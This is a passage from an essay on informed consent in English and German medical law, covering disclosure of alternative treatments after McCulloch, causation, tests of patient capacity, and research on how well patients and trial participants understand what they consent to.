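Neil McCulloch, 39, went into hospital twice in the spring of 2012 with chest pains. Tests suggested pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and showed fluid in the sac. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, visited him on 3 April. He told her he had no chest pain, and she was not certain of the diagnosis. She did not prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen or discuss one with him. He went home on 6 April and died the next day, after the fluid stopped his heart from filling.

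McCulloch's family argued that Labinjoh should have told him about the drugs. Their expert said that doctors usually prescribe them for pericarditis even when the patient has no pain, because reducing the inflammation also reduces the fluid. The hospital's expert said that the drugs offered no clear benefit without pain and might have upset McCulloch's stomach, which was already troubling him. The trial judge found both views reasonable, so the family would lose if the professional practice test applied. The family asked the Supreme Court to let judges decide which alternatives were reasonable, considering what the patient would have found significant.

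The court refused, and explained the law with an imaginary patient whose condition has ten possible treatments, each of which some responsible body of doctors would support. If his doctor judges that only four are reasonable for him, and a responsible body of doctors supports that judgment, she need not mention the other six. She must tell him about all four, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, and about having no treatment if that is also reasonable. She can't mention only the one she prefers, or leave one out because he seems uninterested, though he may ask to hear less.

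| Question | Who settles it if the patient sues |
|---|---|
| Which risks should the doctor have known about? | Medical opinion |
| Which treatments were reasonable for this patient? | Medical opinion |
| Which of the known risks were material? | The judge, from the patient's position |
| Did she have to describe every reasonable treatment? | The judge, who will normally say yes |

In England and Scotland, a urologist who honestly thinks that monitoring is unsuitable for a man's prostate cancer may offer him only surgery and radiotherapy, provided that a responsible body of urologists would agree with her. She may do this even if she knows that the urologist in the next town would have offered monitoring. The man still makes the final decision, but he chooses between surgery and radiotherapy without knowing about monitoring.

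The judges reasoned that working out which treatments suit a patient takes medical skill, just as working out the risks does, and that *Montgomery* had left such matters to doctors. Otherwise a doctor might have to describe a treatment she thought was wrong for her patient, such as a common drug that would react dangerously with something he already takes. The judges also thought that patients would understand less if they had to hear about every possibility, and that doctors would find it hard to predict what a court might later call reasonable, so they might list everything to protect themselves.

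Guildhall Chambers' *Back to the drawing board for patient autonomy* (2023) defends the decision as a clarification of *Montgomery* rather than a retreat from it. The passage that sets out the duty does describe risks as "material" and alternatives as "reasonable", which suggests the judges had two different tests in mind.

Heywood and Miola (2025), in *Back to the future*, argue that the court confused finding the possible treatments, which takes medical expertise, with deciding whether to tell the patient about them, which does not. They quote the *Montgomery* judges, who said that doctors' expertise about risks doesn't mean they alone should decide whether to discuss an alternative treatment. They also point out that a patient who never hears about an option can't seek a second opinion on it. He could ask his doctor what else is available, but that again favours patients who already know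 something, which the court had disliked about *Sidaway*.

Heywood and Miola reply that the doctor could explain the drug's dangerous reaction in a sentence or two. The test they favour would not make her provide or recommend anything against her judgement. She would only have to say that other doctors see it differently, if a patient would find that significant. They add that the court cited no evidence that doctors would start listing everything.

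Heywood and Miola have the stronger argument where a doctor knows that respected colleagues would offer a treatment she wouldn't. Telling the patient would take very little time, and it might matter to him a great deal. The court considered this situation and found no duty to tell him, mainly because it saw a conflict in requiring a doctor to mention a treatment she doesn't think reasonable. But doctors routinely describe treatments they advise against. Although Labinjoh did not consider draining the fluid a reasonable option, she had discussed it with McCulloch and advised him against it.

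The court's position is stronger when there are many alternatives. Some responsible doctor will support almost any treatment that isn't quackery, and a patient who has to hear why his doctor rejects six treatments may take in less about the four she would offer. Limiting the duty to well-known disagreements within the profession would solve most of this problem, though courts would then have to decide which disagreements are well known.

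Heywood and Miola also worry about doctors leaving out treatments because their hospital lacks the equipment or they lack the training. *McCulloch* may not permit doctors to leave out treatments for these reasons. The judges used "reasonable" to mean clinically appropriate, and a treatment can be clinically appropriate for a patient even if it is only available in another city. Labinjoh's reasons were clinical, so the court did not have to address this question.

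A 1997 ruling, *Bolitho*, still allows courts to reject medical opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis. Heywood and Miola doubt that this will protect patients much here. The trial judge in *McCulloch* considered whether the opinion of the hospital's expert was logical and decided that it was.

The barristers Kriti Upadhyay and Sophie Holme still treated *McCulloch* as the leading authority on alternative treatments in *Informed Consent*, their January 2026 summary of the law. The Court of Appeal has since ruled on treatment decisions for adults who lack capacity, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026), but that case did not concern what doctors must tell patients who can decide for themselves.

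### Proving that a warning would have changed the decision

A patient whose doctor failed to warn her of a risk must also prove causation to win her case. This normally means showing that she would have avoided the injury if she had known about the risk. Negligence law compensates people for harm that someone's carelessness caused, and a patient who would have had the operation anyway would have run the same risk even if she had been warned.

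This makes negligence law a rather indirect way to protect a patient's authority. If Montgomery's baby had been born safely, she would have had no claim, even though McLellan would have withheld the same information.

Causation is also hard to prove, because the patient has to say what she would have done if she had been warned, and she says it knowing how badly things turned out. The trial judge didn't believe Montgomery's claim that she would have asked for a caesarean. The Supreme Court reversed him on this too, largely because of McLellan's own evidence. She had testified that Montgomery, like any diabetic patient, would "no doubt" have requested one if told of the risk, and that this was why she hadn't told her.

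Few claimants get that sort of help from the doctor they are suing. In *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018), a woman had developed permanent nerve pain after a hysterectomy. She lost partly because gynaecologists in 2008 did not know enough about the risk to have a duty to warn of it. The judge also found that she would have gone ahead even if she had been warned, since she had insisted on the operation and turned down other treatments. Marnham and Warner's *Bilal and Malik v St George's University Hospital NHS Trust* (2023) describes a later case about spinal surgery, in which the trial judge was not satisfied that the patient would have refused the operation, delayed it or sought another opinion.

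Courts have relaxed the rule slightly. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon had not warned his patient of a 1 to 2 percent risk of serious nerve damage. She said that she would not have had the operation when she did, but couldn't say that she would never have had it. A later operation would have carried the same risk, but a majority of the House of Lords decided that her evidence was enough. In *Duce*, the Court of Appeal read that decision narrowly and said that a patient must still prove she would not have consented to the operation on that date.

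Some courts avoid relying on the patient's word about what they would have chosen. The *Canterbury* court worried about hindsight, so it asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. This test is harder to fake, but it fits poorly with the purpose of disclosure, which doctors owe patients so that they can decide by their own values. A man who would have given up a better chance of survival to protect his sex life may lose his case because most men wouldn't have.

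German law puts more of the burden on the doctor. Since 2013, sections 630d to 630h of the German Civil Code have set out the rules on consent. The doctor must explain the treatment and its risks in a conversation, early enough for the patient to think it over, and a written form can only supplement this. In court, the doctor has to prove that she gave the explanation and obtained consent. If she can't, she may still argue that the patient would have agreed anyway. The patient can generally answer this by showing plausibly that, with proper information, he would have faced a real dilemma, and he doesn't have to prove what he would have decided.

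Doctors in Germany also keep some control over the list of options. The German Civil Code requires them to mention alternatives when several methods are equally indicated and customary in medicine but differ significantly in their burdens, risks or chances of success. Patients can't expect to hear about every treatment that some doctor would support.

### Claims and consultations since Montgomery

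The year after *Montgomery*, the Royal College of Surgeons warned of "a dramatic increase in the number of litigation pay-outs" unless hospitals changed how they obtained consent, according to BioEdge's *A landmark case transforms informed consent in the UK*. The Supreme Court had already accepted in its ruling that outcomes in court would become less predictable, but it thought that patients who knew the risks and took responsibility for their choice might be less likely to sue.

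Even a clear rise in claims after 2015 would be hard to interpret. English courts had been moving towards the patient standard since 1999, so the judgment was not a sudden change, and more patients may have sued because the case was in the news. Its effect on consultations is even harder to measure. Heywood and Miola point out that nobody can say how much doctors think about the law in their everyday work.

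Patients don't win consent cases automatically. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Informed consent and the temptations of hindsight* (2025) describes a woman who sued after haemorrhoid surgery. She said her surgeon had presented the operation as the only real option, and that she would have chosen conservative treatment if he had advised her properly. The judge found that the consultation and a leaflet together had given her enough information. Under *Montgomery*, doctors can't meet their duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely collecting signatures, but a leaflet can evidently still help a surgeon's defence.

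In some respects, professional guidance now goes further than the courts. Upadhyay and Holme describe a consent toolkit that the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, updated in 2025. It advises doctors to find out about patients' values and give them time to reflect. If a patient asks for a treatment that the doctor thinks is inappropriate, the doctor should discuss the patient's reasons, explain the refusal and tell the patient that they can seek a second opinion.

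All of this takes time. In *Montgomery*, the Supreme Court answered that hurried doctors most need a legal duty to stop and talk. Upadhyay and Holme are less hopeful about a locum GP with five to ten minutes for a patient she has never met.

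## How competent must a patient be to keep the decision?

Doctors owe their explanations to patients who have the capacity to decide. If a patient lacks capacity, other people decide for him. The legal standard for capacity is fairly low, even though so much depends on it.

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test. Doctors must assume that a patient has capacity unless someone shows that he probably lacks it, and they can't treat him as incapable merely because his decision is unwise. Before treating him as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help him do so. The official notes to the Act suggest finding somewhere he feels comfortable, or bringing in an expert who can help him express his views.

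A patient lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. This information includes the foreseeable consequences of choosing either way and of not choosing. Doctors may explain it in simple words or pictures, and he needs to remember it only for a short time.

A man who can't follow his urologist's percentages because he never learned statistics still has capacity, since his difficulty doesn't come from an impairment of his mind or brain. He therefore keeps the right to make the decision, even though he may make it badly.

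Capacity also varies from one decision to another. In *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014), surgeons wanted to amputate part of a 62-year-old woman's leg after she had lost her foot to gangrene. JB had paranoid schizophrenia but didn't believe she was mentally ill, and the hospital argued that she plainly couldn't decide about her psychiatric treatment. The judge, Peter Jackson, held that she could still decide about her leg. She needed only the "broad, general understanding" that the law requires of everyone else. She had avoided the subject and changed her mind, but Jackson thought people commonly do this when facing an unpleasant choice.

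There are good reasons to set a low standard for competence. A patient who fails the test loses the final say over their own body, and many ordinary adults would fail a demanding test, because they often misunderstand what they have agreed to. Doctors usually apply the test themselves, and they are most likely to consider it when a patient has rejected their advice. A harder test would therefore make it easier for them to override a refusal.

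### The four abilities

Most clinicians and researchers use an account of capacity by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. It requires a patient to understand the information, appreciate that it applies to him, reason about his options and express a choice. Understanding and appreciation are easy to confuse. A patient who accurately explains what gangrene does to a foot while insisting that his own black toes are healthy understands the disease without appreciating that he has it.

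Appelbaum and Grisso turned this account into an interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). The interviewer explains to the patient his condition and treatment, asks him questions, and scores the answers.

| Ability | What the interviewer looks for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | He can describe the disorder, the treatment, and its benefits and risks in his own words | 0–6 |
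| Appreciation | He accepts that he has the disorder and that treatment might help, or has non-delusional reasons for doubting it | 0–4 |
| Reasoning | He compares the options, works out how each would affect his life, and makes a choice that fits his reasons | 0–8 |
| Expressing a choice | He states a choice | 0–2 |

The MacCAT-T has no pass mark, so a clinician has to judge whether the patient did well enough. A total score would be misleading, because a patient who does well on everything else may still lack capacity if a delusion makes him deny that he is ill. The English statute does not list appreciation separately, but such a delusion can stop a patient from understanding or weighing the information.

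The interview grew out of the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, in which Grisso and Appelbaum compared people in hospital with schizophrenia, depression or heart disease with people outside hospital. According to the review *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, 22 of the 92 patients with major depression did poorly on at least one of understanding, appreciation and reasoning, and half of those 22 had trouble with appreciation. About three-quarters of the patients with depression showed no impairment on any of the three, and a poor score on one ability isn't a legal finding of incapacity.

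### A patient who refuses an amputation

*Re C* (1994) shows how impaired a patient can be and still be judged competent. C, a 68-year-old man with chronic paranoid schizophrenia, had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, when he developed gangrene in his foot in September 1993. A surgeon thought C would soon die without a below-knee amputation and gave him at most a 15 percent chance of surviving with gentler treatment. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one."

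*The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, reports that the surgeon booked the operation hoping C would change his mind, and that the Broadmoor authorities thought for a while that they could go ahead if two surgeons agreed he was incapable. C then agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, and it worked. But the hospital wouldn't promise never to amputate, so he asked the High Court to forbid it.

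The Independent's *Law Report* (1993) sets out Mr Justice Thorpe's three-stage test: the patient must take in and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. C passed the first stage without much difficulty, but the second was harder. He had delusions of an international medical career in which he had never lost a patient, and he was convinced that God would not let him die. An outside psychiatrist thought that C didn't really believe he might die soon, but couldn't tell whether this was due to his illness or an ordinary conviction. The judge was satisfied that C believed the information "in his own way".

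The same psychiatrist doubted that C could evaluate what he had been told, but thought him capable of deciding. C had a clear reason for his choice. He didn't want to live with one foot, and he followed medical advice about everything else. The amputation itself carried a 15 percent risk of death. Thorpe ruled that C had capacity and barred the hospital from amputating, then or later, without his written consent.

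C would probably have failed the test if he had thought his foot was healthy, or that his doctors had caused the gangrene to harm him. He had delusions of persecution, but the psychiatrist found no sign that he blamed the people treating him. Solicitors Journal's *Shield bearers* describes a woman with schizophrenia who believed that her lost toes would grow back or that doctors could reattach them. Someone who believes this can't weigh the loss of a foot, because she doesn't think it would be permanent.

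In a more recent case, LE, a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and diabetes, lacked capacity. She had gangrene in her fingers and toes, but she believed the dead tissue was dirt and would wash off, according to Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026). The judge met her, heard that she didn't want to die, and authorised the amputation.

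C's beliefs were not obviously saner than LE's, but LE's refusal depended on her mistaken belief that she did not have gangrene. She wanted to live, so she would have had a strong reason to accept surgery if someone had convinced her that she had it. C had said that he preferred death to losing a foot, so he could still have refused even if someone had convinced him that God might let him die.

### How often patients lack capacity

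*Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) reviewed 43 studies and found that 2.8 percent of healthy elderly people and 26 percent of medical inpatients lacked the capacity to make medical decisions. Clinicians recognised incapacity in only 42 percent of the patients affected, but they rarely judged a capable patient to lack capacity. The review's figures imply that among 100 medical inpatients, clinicians would identify about 11 of the 26 who lacked capacity and wrongly judge about 4 of the other 74 to lack it.

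In *Prevalence of mental incapacity in medical inpatients and associated risk factors*, Raymont, Bingley and colleagues (2004) studied 302 consecutive patients admitted to a hospital with acute illness. They counted 72 as lacking capacity without an interview because these patients were unconscious, severely impaired or unable to express a choice. Another 71 refused to take part or didn't speak English. The researchers interviewed the remaining 159, using the MacCAT-T and their own clinical judgement, and found that 31 percent lacked capacity. The patients' own medical teams had noticed only 12 of 50 such cases. Raymont and colleagues estimated that at least 40 percent of the whole sample lacked capacity, which is roughly the figure if all 71 patients who weren't assessed could decide for themselves.

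Other researchers have found less hidden incapacity. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, a study of acute medical wards, found that 52 of 195 patients could not consent. Of these, 38 were obvious cases because they were unconscious, couldn't communicate or were too impaired to recall their name or date of birth. A psychiatric assessment found only 14 more among the other 157.

A psychiatric diagnosis is a poor guide to who lacks capacity. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) combined 58 studies and put the average rate of incapacity at 45 percent in psychiatric settings and 34 percent in medical ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors who question capacity only in patients with a diagnosis like schizophrenia will overlook many medical patients who lack it, such as confused patients with pneumonia.

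These percentages depend heavily on the standard researchers use to judge capacity. A newer review by Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues (2024), *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients*, describes a group of 215 patients in which 1.86 percent were wholly incapable by a very lenient MacCAT-T cut-off, while the figure by Irish legal criteria was 34.9 percent. Two assessors who used the same method usually agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same standard but not that the standard was right.

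Doctors can also change the result by how much they tell a patient and when they assess him. In one study that Marcó-García and colleagues describe, the share of patients who couldn't express a choice between two medicines and no treatment rose from about 25 to 37.5 percent when they received more information. In another, the share who lacked capacity fell from 24.3 percent at admission to 5.4 percent at follow-up. If a treatment can wait, postponing the decision may allow the patient to make it himself.

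Doctors probably miss so many cases because they have little reason to question a patient who agrees with them. Some also misunderstand the test. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, a 2026 article on training junior doctors, cites research by Ganzini and colleagues, who found that physicians commonly equate cognitive impairment with incapacity and assume that patients have either full capacity or none.

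### Should the bar rise with the stakes?

A patient who is rather confused can still decide whether to have a plaster on a cut, but many people think he should have to be more competent to refuse treatment that would save his life. The English Court of Appeal took this view in *Re T* (1992), in which a woman had signed a form refusing a blood transfusion under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The court said that doctors should ask whether a patient's capacity had fallen below the level needed for "a refusal of that importance". It allowed the transfusion, partly because T might not have known that her life could depend on it. Many legal systems require more capacity for more serious interventions, according to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*.

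The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the best-known defence of this sliding scale in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They argued that a capacity test has to balance respect for a patient's choices against protecting him from harm. If his choice is likely to be much worse for him than the alternatives, protection counts for more, and he should have to meet a higher standard.

Suppose a feverish man with pneumonia knows that antibiotics are for his chest but can't follow much else. If he accepts them, he will almost certainly benefit, so a weak grasp of the facts seems good enough. If he refuses, he may die, so his doctor should expect him to show that he understands that risk. He could therefore be competent to accept the antibiotics but not to refuse them.

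Mark Wicclair, another philosopher, thought this result counted against the theory, because a patient has to understand the same facts whether he accepts or refuses a treatment. Wicclair agreed that more complicated decisions require more ability, but a dangerous decision can be very simple. He also suspected that the sliding scale disguises paternalism. A doctor who overrides a competent patient for the patient's own good has to defend doing so, but under a sliding scale she can call him incompetent instead.

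Brock replied that the purpose of assessing capacity is to settle whether a patient's choice should stand, so the likely results of the choice matter as well as the patient's mental skill. On this view, it is not paradoxical to require a higher level of capacity from a patient who refuses treatment than from one who accepts it.

Wicclair's worry is realistic, though. C's psychiatrist was sure he lacked capacity, but nobody had told her that the smaller operation had made his death less likely. Thorpe rejected her evidence partly because he thought her fear that C would die had affected her judgment of his capacity. In JB's case, doctors doubted her capacity while she was refusing amputation, but once she consented, a surgeon wrote that this created a "window of opportunity" to operate. Jackson warned that in hard cases people may treat a patient as capable only while she follows medical advice.

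One compromise is to keep the standard the same but check more carefully when more is at stake. The doctor might accept the feverish man's consent after a minute, but spend half an hour making sure he understood what refusing would mean. This avoids most of the oddity, since she is looking for the same abilities either way. But if she overrides him whenever she still has doubts, she has reversed the presumption of capacity. One of JB's psychiatrists wrote that "one needs to be certain of her capacity", and Jackson pointed out that this didn't fit the law, which required the hospital to show that she probably lacked it.

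The sliding scale also conflicts with Dougherty's example of the drunk patient who needs anti-nausea medicine, where refusing seemed to take less capacity than accepting. Both intuitions can be right, because nausea passes and untreated pneumonia may not. People are reluctant to force treatment on someone who will be fine without it, and much less reluctant when he may die. But that difference concerns when it is justified to force treatment on an impaired person, and doesn't show that he is more capable of deciding when he accepts treatment than when he refuses it.

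### The challenge from the disability convention

Some disability advocates object to having a threshold at all. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires states to recognise that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life", and to give them access to the support they need to use that capacity. Legal capacity means the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognises, whereas doctors assess patients' mental capacity.

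In 2014 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities concluded that states may not take away someone's legal capacity (the right to make decisions that the law recognizes) because they lack mental capacity (the ability to make decisions). It wanted states to replace substitute decision-making, in which a court, doctor or guardian decides for a person, with supported decision-making, in which others help the person reach and communicate a decision. A supporter might be a trusted friend who explains the options slowly, or someone who can interpret the gestures of a person who doesn't speak. If nobody can find out what the person wants even after serious effort, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, rather than on their own view of what is best for the person.

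The committee's first main criticism of capacity tests was that states apply them in a way that discriminates against disabled people. The English statute can be criticized for this because it requires an impairment of the mind or brain. A healthy man who refuses surgery for absurd reasons keeps his authority to decide, while a man with schizophrenia who gives the same reasons may have to defend his. The committee's other main criticism was that the tests assume assessors can accurately judge how someone else's mind works. The psychologist who assessed JB one morning and again that afternoon reached opposite conclusions.

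Defenders of capacity tests can answer the first criticism by dropping the impairment condition and applying the same functional test to everyone. The second gives doctors a reason to assess patients more carefully, but it doesn't help with people who plainly can't decide however much support they get, such as unconscious patients. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in 2015 that a complete ban on substitute decisions could leave people without treatment during a severe mental illness, and so undermine other rights, such as those to health and life.

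LE is a difficult case for the committee's approach. She wanted both to keep her fingers and toes and to live. If a supporter had followed her stated refusal, she would have faced a very high risk of sepsis and death because she had mistaken gangrene for dirt. If the supporter had instead treated her wish to live as her real will, they would have authorised surgery over her objection, much as the judge did. The committee's approach would require the supporter to give different reasons, which has some value, but someone else would still have chosen between her two wishes.

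The case for more support is much stronger than the case for abolishing the threshold. Marcó-García and colleagues note that Spain has replaced rulings of incapacity with rulings that designate someone to help a disabled person make decisions without overriding their will. England and Wales kept the functional test, but a patient who fails it doesn't lose all influence over the decision. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the judge, Jackson, refused to authorise an amputation for an elderly man with schizophrenia who lacked capacity but opposed the operation. The UK Human Rights Blog (2015) reports him saying that incapacity is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights, and that courts should not automatically discount what an incapable person wants. LE's judge, however, gave her wishes limited weight because they rested on a delusion, according to Ciccognani's *When Autonomy meets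 Urgency in Medical Decisions*.

The UK Supreme Court has since gone further on confinement, ruling that people who lack the capacity to decide where they live and how others care for them can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of their liberty (39 Essex Chambers, *Mental Capacity Report*, 2026). The ruling did not concern surgery. A surgeon still needs either consent from a patient who passes the 2005 test or a lawful decision in the patient's best interests.

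## How much do patients understand of what they consent to?

A patient who has capacity can understand what his doctor tells him, but he may still misunderstand it. Most research on this concerns people who have agreed to join clinical trials rather than to have ordinary treatment, and the two groups need to understand different things. A man who agrees to prostate surgery needs to know how the operation might help or harm him. If he joins a trial that compares surgery with radiotherapy, he also needs to know that he will be given one or the other at random, and that he can leave the trial at any time.

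### What trial participants know

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that used questionnaires to test trial participants' understanding. It left out studies that only asked people whether they felt well informed. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) averaged the results of 103 studies, many of which used interviews.

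| What participants should understand | Lowest and highest results (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska) | Average (Tam and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| They can leave at any time | 63–100% | 76% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 54–96% | 75% |
| The risks and side effects | 7–100% | 67% |
| Some people may get a placebo, a dummy treatment | 13–87% | 53% |
| Chance decides who gets which treatment (randomisation) | 10–96% | 52% |

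Most participants know they can refuse or leave, but they have more trouble understanding how the trial works. The 67 percent figure also overstates how well they understand the risks, because only 55 percent could name even one.

The ranges are wide partly because the studies tested very different people in different ways. Among people asked to join a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85 percent in towns but only 21 percent in the countryside knew that taking part was voluntary. Only 7 percent of the whole group understood the side effects. The 100 percent for risks comes from a study of people with multiple sclerosis, who could look up the answers in the consent form. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only half of participants understand basics such as the right to leave. This understates their own figures, since even the lowest result for the right to leave was 63 percent.

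Still, in some groups most people don't know even that they can withdraw. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* describes a nutrition survey in western Ethiopia in which 27 percent of participants knew they could withdraw and 26 percent knew it was research. Not knowing about withdrawal is worse than being confused about placebos, because people can't use their authority to leave if they don't know they have it.

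A newer and larger analysis gives inconsistent percentages. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, pooled 117 studies with 22,118 participants. They reported that 97.5 percent understood confidentiality, 39.4 percent understood randomisation and only 4.8 percent understood placebos. But when they grouped the studies by how developed the countries were, the figures for placebos were 25, 43 and 64 percent. An overall average should fall between the lowest and highest of these, and 4.8 percent doesn't. The overall figures for confidentiality and randomisation also fall outside the range for their country groups. The analysis supports the earlier finding that participants struggle most with placebos and randomisation, but its exact percentages deserve little weight.

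Tam and colleagues found no improvement in participants' understanding over 30 years, even after the World Health Organization issued guidelines on running trials properly. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or participants may already understand as much as they ever will. Their data may also have been too limited to show a modest improvement.

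### The therapeutic misconception

Many participants mistake a trial for ordinary care. This mistake, called the therapeutic misconception, helps explain why randomisation is so hard to grasp. According to ASAHP's *Therapeutic Misunderstandings in Modern Research*, researchers first described it about four decades ago, while studying what people understood about a randomised trial of a psychiatric drug.

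In ordinary care, a doctor recommends a treatment because she thinks it suits the patient, and she can change it if it isn't working. In a randomised trial, patients receive a randomly assigned treatment, a written protocol limits how far doctors can adjust it, and some of the tests only collect data. People used to ordinary care naturally assume that a doctor in a trial is still choosing the treatment she thinks suits them.

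An interview in *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* shows that the misconception can persist after a correct explanation. The patient knew that a computer would allocate treatments at random, but he thought staff would enter details of his condition and the computer would use them to choose the more appropriate treatment. He expected his bad symptoms to influence the result. A clinician in the same study recalled patients who agreed to join and then asked which treatment the clinician would pick for them.

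It is hard to say how common the misconception is, because researchers define it differently. Tam and colleagues found that 62 percent of participants were free of it, but they counted people as having it if they didn't realise that the treatment might fail. That definition leaves out people who know a drug may fail but still believe their doctor chose it for them, and it can include people who understand randomisation but are too hopeful. In an American study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, all 50 cancer patients knew they were taking part in research, but only 20 percent understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks.

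In *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017), Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues found that explaining the scientific reasons for how trials work reduced the misconception without making people less willing to join. However, the trials were hypothetical, and Medical Xpress's *Improving patient consent without diminishing clinical trial enrollment* (2017) reports that the participants were disproportionately white, female and well educated.

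### What patients expect from treatment

Patients in ordinary care are right to think that their doctor recommends a treatment with them in mind, but they often expect the treatment to do more than it can.

Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread at diagnosis. Chemotherapy can extend such patients' lives by weeks or months and may ease their symptoms, but it doesn't cure them. Four to seven months after diagnosis, interviewers asked the patients, or people answering for those too ill, how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. The correct answer was "not at all likely", but 69 percent of patients with lung cancer and 81 percent of those with colorectal cancer did not give it.

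This strict way of counting groups patients who said "a little likely" or "don't know" with those who fully expected a cure. Some patients may also have known the truth but been unwilling to say it to a stranger on the phone.

Studies that asked patients in other ways found that a smaller share expected a cure. According to Weeks and colleagues, most earlier studies asked patients whether their treatment was meant to cure the cancer or relieve its effects, and only a minority said cure. In *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy*, patients chose their expectations from a list, and 8 of 29 patients under 70 and 1 of 15 older patients expected a cure. In *Relevant Study*, a survey of people with advanced pancreatic cancer, most knew that treatment aimed to control the disease and its symptoms.

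Many patients with advanced cancer still misunderstand whether treatment can cure them. In *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, 74 percent of 986 patients treated between 2020 and 2023 were wrong about this. In *Expectations concerning cancer treatment*, a study of advanced lung cancer that surgeons could not remove, 58 percent of patients had very high expectations of a cure, while oncologists had such expectations in 6 percent of cases.

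A mistake like this can change what a patient chooses. Weeks and colleagues cite studies in which people with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for even a 1 percent chance of cure, but would refuse it for a substantially longer life without a cure. So some of the patients who thought chemotherapy might cure them may have agreed to treatment they would otherwise have refused.

Patients who rated their doctors' communication highly were more likely to be wrong. Among those who gave a perfect score, 74 percent of lung patients and 85 percent of colorectal patients did not give the correct answer, compared with 61 and 72 percent among those who gave the lowest scores. Perhaps patients mark doctors down for being blunt, or hopeful people give higher ratings. Weeks and colleagues had no recordings of the consultations, so they couldn't tell, but a doctor can't assume that a satisfied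 patient has understood her.

Heart patients make a similar mistake about stents, the small mesh tubes that hold narrowed arteries open. Stents help people during a heart attack, and they can relieve chest pain that drugs don't control. But in people with stable heart disease, trials have found that adding a stent to drug treatment doesn't reduce the risk of death or heart attack. *Refining a brief decision aid in stable CAD* describes a study in which Whittle and colleagues interviewed 1,650 patients and their doctors after the patients had X-rays of their heart arteries. 83 percent of the patients expected treatment to help them live longer, even though their cardiologists did not. The King's Fund report found much the same among patients with angina. Some of these patients might have wanted a stent anyway to relieve their pain, but someone with mild pain might well prefer tablets if they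 knew a stent wouldn't prolong their life.

Doctors can also expect too much from treatment. Tammy Hoffmann and Chris Del Mar reviewed studies of patients' expectations, then studies of clinicians' expectations, and found that clinicians misjudge benefits too. In *Why Does a Cardiologist Believe in a Therapy?*, Foley, Rajkumar and colleagues (2024) say that cardiologists enthusiastically support many treatments that lack the placebo-controlled evidence they should have. They point out that a procedure, unlike a drug, has a physical effect that the cardiologist can see and has usually produced by hand. A cardiologist who has just watched an artery open may find it hard to believe that the patient is no safer than before. Some patients who seem to have misunderstood their doctors may therefore be repeating their doctors' own mistaken beliefs.

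### Recall and understanding

Researchers who question patients weeks after they consented are testing memory as well as understanding. A man may weigh the risk of incontinence carefully, choose surgery, and forget the percentage before anyone asks him. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review includes a Canadian study that questioned people between two months and five years after they agreed to join a trial. Tam and colleagues found that the later researchers tested participants, the fewer could name a risk. People can also remember an explanation without understanding it, like the cancer patient who knew that a computer would allocate treatments at random but didn't understand what that meant.

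Measured understanding also depends on the type of question. Someone who guesses at true-or-false questions will get about half of them right. When participants had to answer open questions in their own words, fewer could give the purpose of the trial, explain that they were free to refuse or leave, or name a risk.

Asking people whether they understand is even less reliable. In an Argentine study of 105 trial participants, 51 percent rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14 percent scored highly on a test. *Trial participants' self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets* (Shiely, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found that many participants said they understood the descriptions of randomisation they were shown, but they may also have overestimated their understanding.

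Researchers also lack a good standard test of understanding. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, a 2026 review of 148 studies, found only three tests with strong evidence of validity (measuring understanding rather than something else) and reliability (giving consistent results). The most widely used test, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, was not one of them. Two of the 14 studies in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review used it, including the Swedish one in which 96 percent knew that taking part was voluntary.

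Memory tests tend to understate how well people understood when they decided, and multiple-choice questions tend to overstate it, so the averages could be too low or too high. Forgetting can explain why a patient fails to name a risk, but it doesn't easily explain the stent results, where most patients expected a benefit that their cardiologists didn't.

### Why patients misunderstand

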